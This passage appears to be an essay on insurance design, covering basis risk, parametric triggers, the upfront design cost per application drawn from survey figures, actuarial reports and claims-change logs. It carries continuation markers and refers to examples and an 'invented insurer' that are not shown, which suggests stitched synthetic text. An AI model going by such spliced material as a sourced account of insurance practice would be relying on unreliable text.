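The industry commentary *Rethinking Basis Risk in Structured Insurance Solutions* (Insurance Journal, 2025) argues that basis risk isn't limited to parametric policies. Ordinary policies can also leave a customer short because they have exclusions and limits, but an adjuster can at least notice a kind of damage that nobody thought of when writing the contract.

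### Where the framing goes

In all three examples, someone still has to frame the problem, but they do it once, in advance, for many cases. The insurers in Gen Re's survey received an average of 108,510 applications each in 2024. If ten people each spent a 1,700-hour working year designing the questions and rules, that would come to about 9 minutes per application. For the smaller insurers, which averaged 19,547 applications, it would be 52 minutes. So environmental control is most worthwhile where a firm handles many similar cases, and it threatens the jobs of people who now handle them one at a time.

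The design also needs upkeep. In the survey, 65% of insurers had made material changes to their underwriting programmes in the previous 12 months, such as adding data sources or updating models. A wind trigger designed for a factory today may no longer suit it once the factory is extended or the climate changes.

Some of this design work is actuarial. Chile's regulator proposed in 2024 that each parametric product should have a signed actuarial report showing that the index is related to the likely damage, according to Garcia Ocampo and Lopez Moreira. Parametric insurance also removes most of the need for a loss reserve, because the insurer knows within days or weeks what it owes. The hard part for the actuary is then working out, before the sale, how often the wind will reach 120 km/h and what that would do to the factory. This won't work for all insurance, since it is hard to think of a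 measurement that could replace, for example, assessing someone's injuries after a car crash.

Reserving for car accidents is therefore harder to reorganise. An insurer that does it four times a year also has few repetitions over which to spread the design cost. A software company could spread that cost over many insurers, but the insurers would first have to record their claims in the same way.

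A cheaper step would be to have the claims department log every change in how it pays claims, so that a machine could look up the reason for a jump in payments like the invented insurer's. But the log would cover only the changes its designer had thought to include. If a court ruling or a shortage of car parts caused the next jump, the log would not show the cause, and an actuary, or an AI agent that had learned to ask good questions, would have to notice that something was missing.
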